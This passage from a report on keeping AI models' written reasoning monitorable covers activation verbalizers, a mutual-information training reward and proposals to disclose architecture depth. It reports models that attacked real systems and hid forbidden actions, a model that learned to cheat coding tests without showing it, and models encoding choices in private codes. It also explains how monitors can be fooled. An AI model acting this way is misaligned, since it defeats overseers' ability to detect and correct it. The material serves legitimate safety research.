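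To check whether such descriptions track real suspicion, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each of many conversations and flagged a conversation as showing suspicion if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test. They flagged only 4% of ordinary coding sessions, and those were about designing tests. They flagged a larger share of real evaluations, and rewriting the evaluations to be more realistic lowered that share. So the method can detect suspicion that a model doesn't put into words, although nobody knows how much it misses.

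Describing every activation would take a great deal of compute, because the verbalizer is as large as the model it describes and writes several short paragraphs about one position in one layer. A developer would probably have to sample a few positions or use a monitor that needs less compute to choose which ones to describe.

Anthropic's interpretability team now gives this kind of work priority. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team has turned from its long-term goal of fully explaining neural networks towards work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another is that Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know what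 the models were thinking. Anthropic now runs production monitors built on tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey says these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, which is consistent with how often they invent details.

### Training the text to stay informative

A developer could instead reward a model for writing reasoning that a monitor can use. But if the reward comes from a particular monitor, the model may learn to satisfy that monitor without revealing more of its reasoning. Bakker and Anwar avoided this when they repaired compressed chains, because their training used no monitor. It increased the mutual information between the chain and the output given the prompt, which is how much reading the chain reduces uncertainty about the output when the prompt is already known.

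The model writes n chains for the same prompt, each followed by an output. The software then calculates how likely each output is after its own chain and how likely it is on average over all n chains:

reward(i) = (1 / length of output i) × ln[p(output i | prompt, chain i) / average over k of p(output i | prompt, chain k)]

Suppose the model choosing between Ana and another applicant outputs a single token. If "Ana" has a probability of 0.9 after the chain that produced it and 0.1 after three other chains, the average is 0.3 and the reward is ln(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. If all four chains are bland comparisons after which "Ana" has a probability of 0.9, the reward is zero. The reward is also zero if the model gives the same answer after every chain, however good its reasoning is. For example, a capable model would always give 21 as the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462.

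The calculation uses only the model's own probabilities, with no labelled examples of misbehaviour, so the training might also help with problems nobody has anticipated. It also doesn't use a specific monitor that the model could learn to fool.

The reward stops rising once a chain is among the most informative quarter of its group, so that training concentrates on the least informative chains. A separate penalty limits how much the model may change the output it gives after a particular chain. Without this penalty, the model could earn the reward with a private code, for instance by starting with "First" whenever it was going to choose Ana.

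High mutual information doesn't guarantee successful monitoring. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) shows that mutual information must be above zero for monitoring to work, but that this isn't enough, because the monitor may fail to extract the information. A chain can also reveal what the model will do without revealing why. For example, "I'll recommend Ana" predicts the output perfectly but leaves out the family tie. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues checked for this by deleting copied answers from the chains, and monitorability hardly changed.

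### How much of the loss can training recover?

Bakker and Anwar first trained gpt-oss-120b to write shorter chains, then applied their method. A judge model graded the chains on Emmons and colleagues' scales for coverage and legibility, and the score is the square root of the product of the two grades:

| Test | Score before shortening | Score after | Share of loss recovered | Share of token savings kept |
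| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond | 3.79 | 3.48 | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.96 | 3.87 | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME | 3.87 | 3.63 | 23.6% | 72.5% |

Shortening the chains had done little damage, so the high recovery percentages correspond to small absolute gains. On GPQA Diamond, recovering 56% of the loss means going from 3.48 to about 3.66. Simply rewarding the model for longer chains also worked well here, so the new objective may not have been essential.

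The new training made a much bigger difference for a model that had learned, under pressure from a monitor, to cheat on coding tests without showing it. A monitor caught 37% of the remaining cheats after the training, compared with 1% before. Rewarding length produced chains just as long, but the monitor caught only 4%. The new training also reduced cheating from 86% of cases to 27%. It therefore changes what a model does as well as what it writes. That change was welcome here, but a developer would have to check that it always is.

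Bakker and Anwar also repeated the prediction task from Chan and colleagues with a larger text monitor. They trained a 7-billion-parameter relative of DeepSeek-R1 and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rates for safe and unsafe answers, in percent:

| Source of harmful requests | Text monitor, before | Text monitor, after | Probe, before | Probe, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
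| HarmBench | 63.8 | 74.6 | 71.4 | 80.2 |
| StrongREJECT | 68.1 | 73.4 | 74.1 | 77.1 |
| SORRY-Bench | 64.5 | 69.8 | 68.5 | 73.6 |

After training, the written reasoning was about as informative as the activations had been before training. It also became slightly shorter, so length can't explain the improvement. Probes on the activations improved too and remained more informative than the text, which suggests that a developer with access to both should use both.

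Nobody has tested whether these improvements survive further training, or whether the method works on a model that can do as much without written reasoning as Astra can. If such a model has already made its decision when it starts to write, training could still make the written reasoning include that decision. Making it include how the model reached the decision would be harder, because the objective rewards only information about the output.

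### Gains from ordinary reinforcement learning

Text can also become more informative without any special objective, as it did early in OpenAI's two large training runs. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, looked for the same effect in two small open models that they trained on tasks whose answers software can check. They measured g-mean², mostly with hint tests. This is the average change over several types of test question:

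| Training tasks | Gain by step 300 | Further gain by step 800 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Following precise instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All types together | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Programming | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early figures are somewhat inflated because they record the highest point in the first 300 steps, which may partly be noise. Later gains look smaller because they are measured from that peak. Still, the choice of training tasks clearly affects monitorability. Science training made one model harder to monitor on programming questions, while adding instruction-following tasks at the end of training made both models easier to monitor. Monitorability didn't reliably rise with capability, so developers can't assume that more capable models will be easier to monitor.

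The cause of the gains also limits their value. As monitorability rose, the models' responses became more predictable and paid more attention to the prompt, but the answers didn't depend more on the written reasoning. A model that attends more closely to its prompt is more likely to mention a hint there, which is what the test measures, but it may be no more likely to disclose a motive that isn't in the prompt. Xiong and colleagues also found smaller gains when they allowed longer responses during training, and lower monitorability on harder questions.

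### Disclosing depth

No training method will keep written reasoning informative if a new architecture removes the model's need to write it. In *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), Redwood Research therefore asks AI companies to report their models' opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of computing steps that passes through no readable text. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best model publicly available six months earlier, including internal research prototypes.

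Outside evaluators would verify the figures, but they might not need to see the designs. Redwood Research thinks interviews with employees could be enough, if employees also had a way to report false statements to the evaluators. A company could give its model's depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's, which reveals less about the architecture. It would also publish a policy on how it weighs monitorability against performance and, perhaps every six months, its evidence on monitorability for outside review.

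Depth suits this purpose because anyone who knows the design can calculate it before training starts, while monitorability scores require a finished model and depend on which tests are used. Exact figures would also be more informative than Pachocki's assurance about Astra, which would still be true if depth had doubled since GPT-4. Sheffield and colleagues point out that doubling depth through loops would equal years of growth in ordinary models.

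But depth stays the same when lower perplexity improves what a model can do without a chain of thought, or when a length penalty makes its written reasoning terser. Agents that share parts of their KV caches can also exchange information that nobody can read while adding very little depth. Redwood Research therefore also suggests measuring how much a new method improves performance without written reasoning, and comparing that with how much it improves performance overall. A method that mostly improved performance without written reasoning would be a warning sign even if depth stayed the same.

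### What would keeping the text cost?

At present, developers give up little by keeping written reasoning, because reasoning in vectors is often less accurate. They would give up more if a denser method were just as accurate. Bakker and Anwar's results give a rough idea of how much extra text is needed to keep reasoning monitorable. On GPQA Diamond, gpt-oss-120b wrote 71 sentences on average before compression and 24 after it. Recovering just over half of the lost monitorability raised the average to 35, which is far less than the original but 44% more than a competitor would generate by leaving its reasoning compressed. Customers notice the price and the wait, and most of them never see the reasoning, so a company that keeps its text informative may lose business to one that doesn't.

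The pressure would increase once a company had built its products around a denser architecture. Redwood Research wants the reports to cover prototypes partly because a design is much easier to abandon while it is still an experiment.
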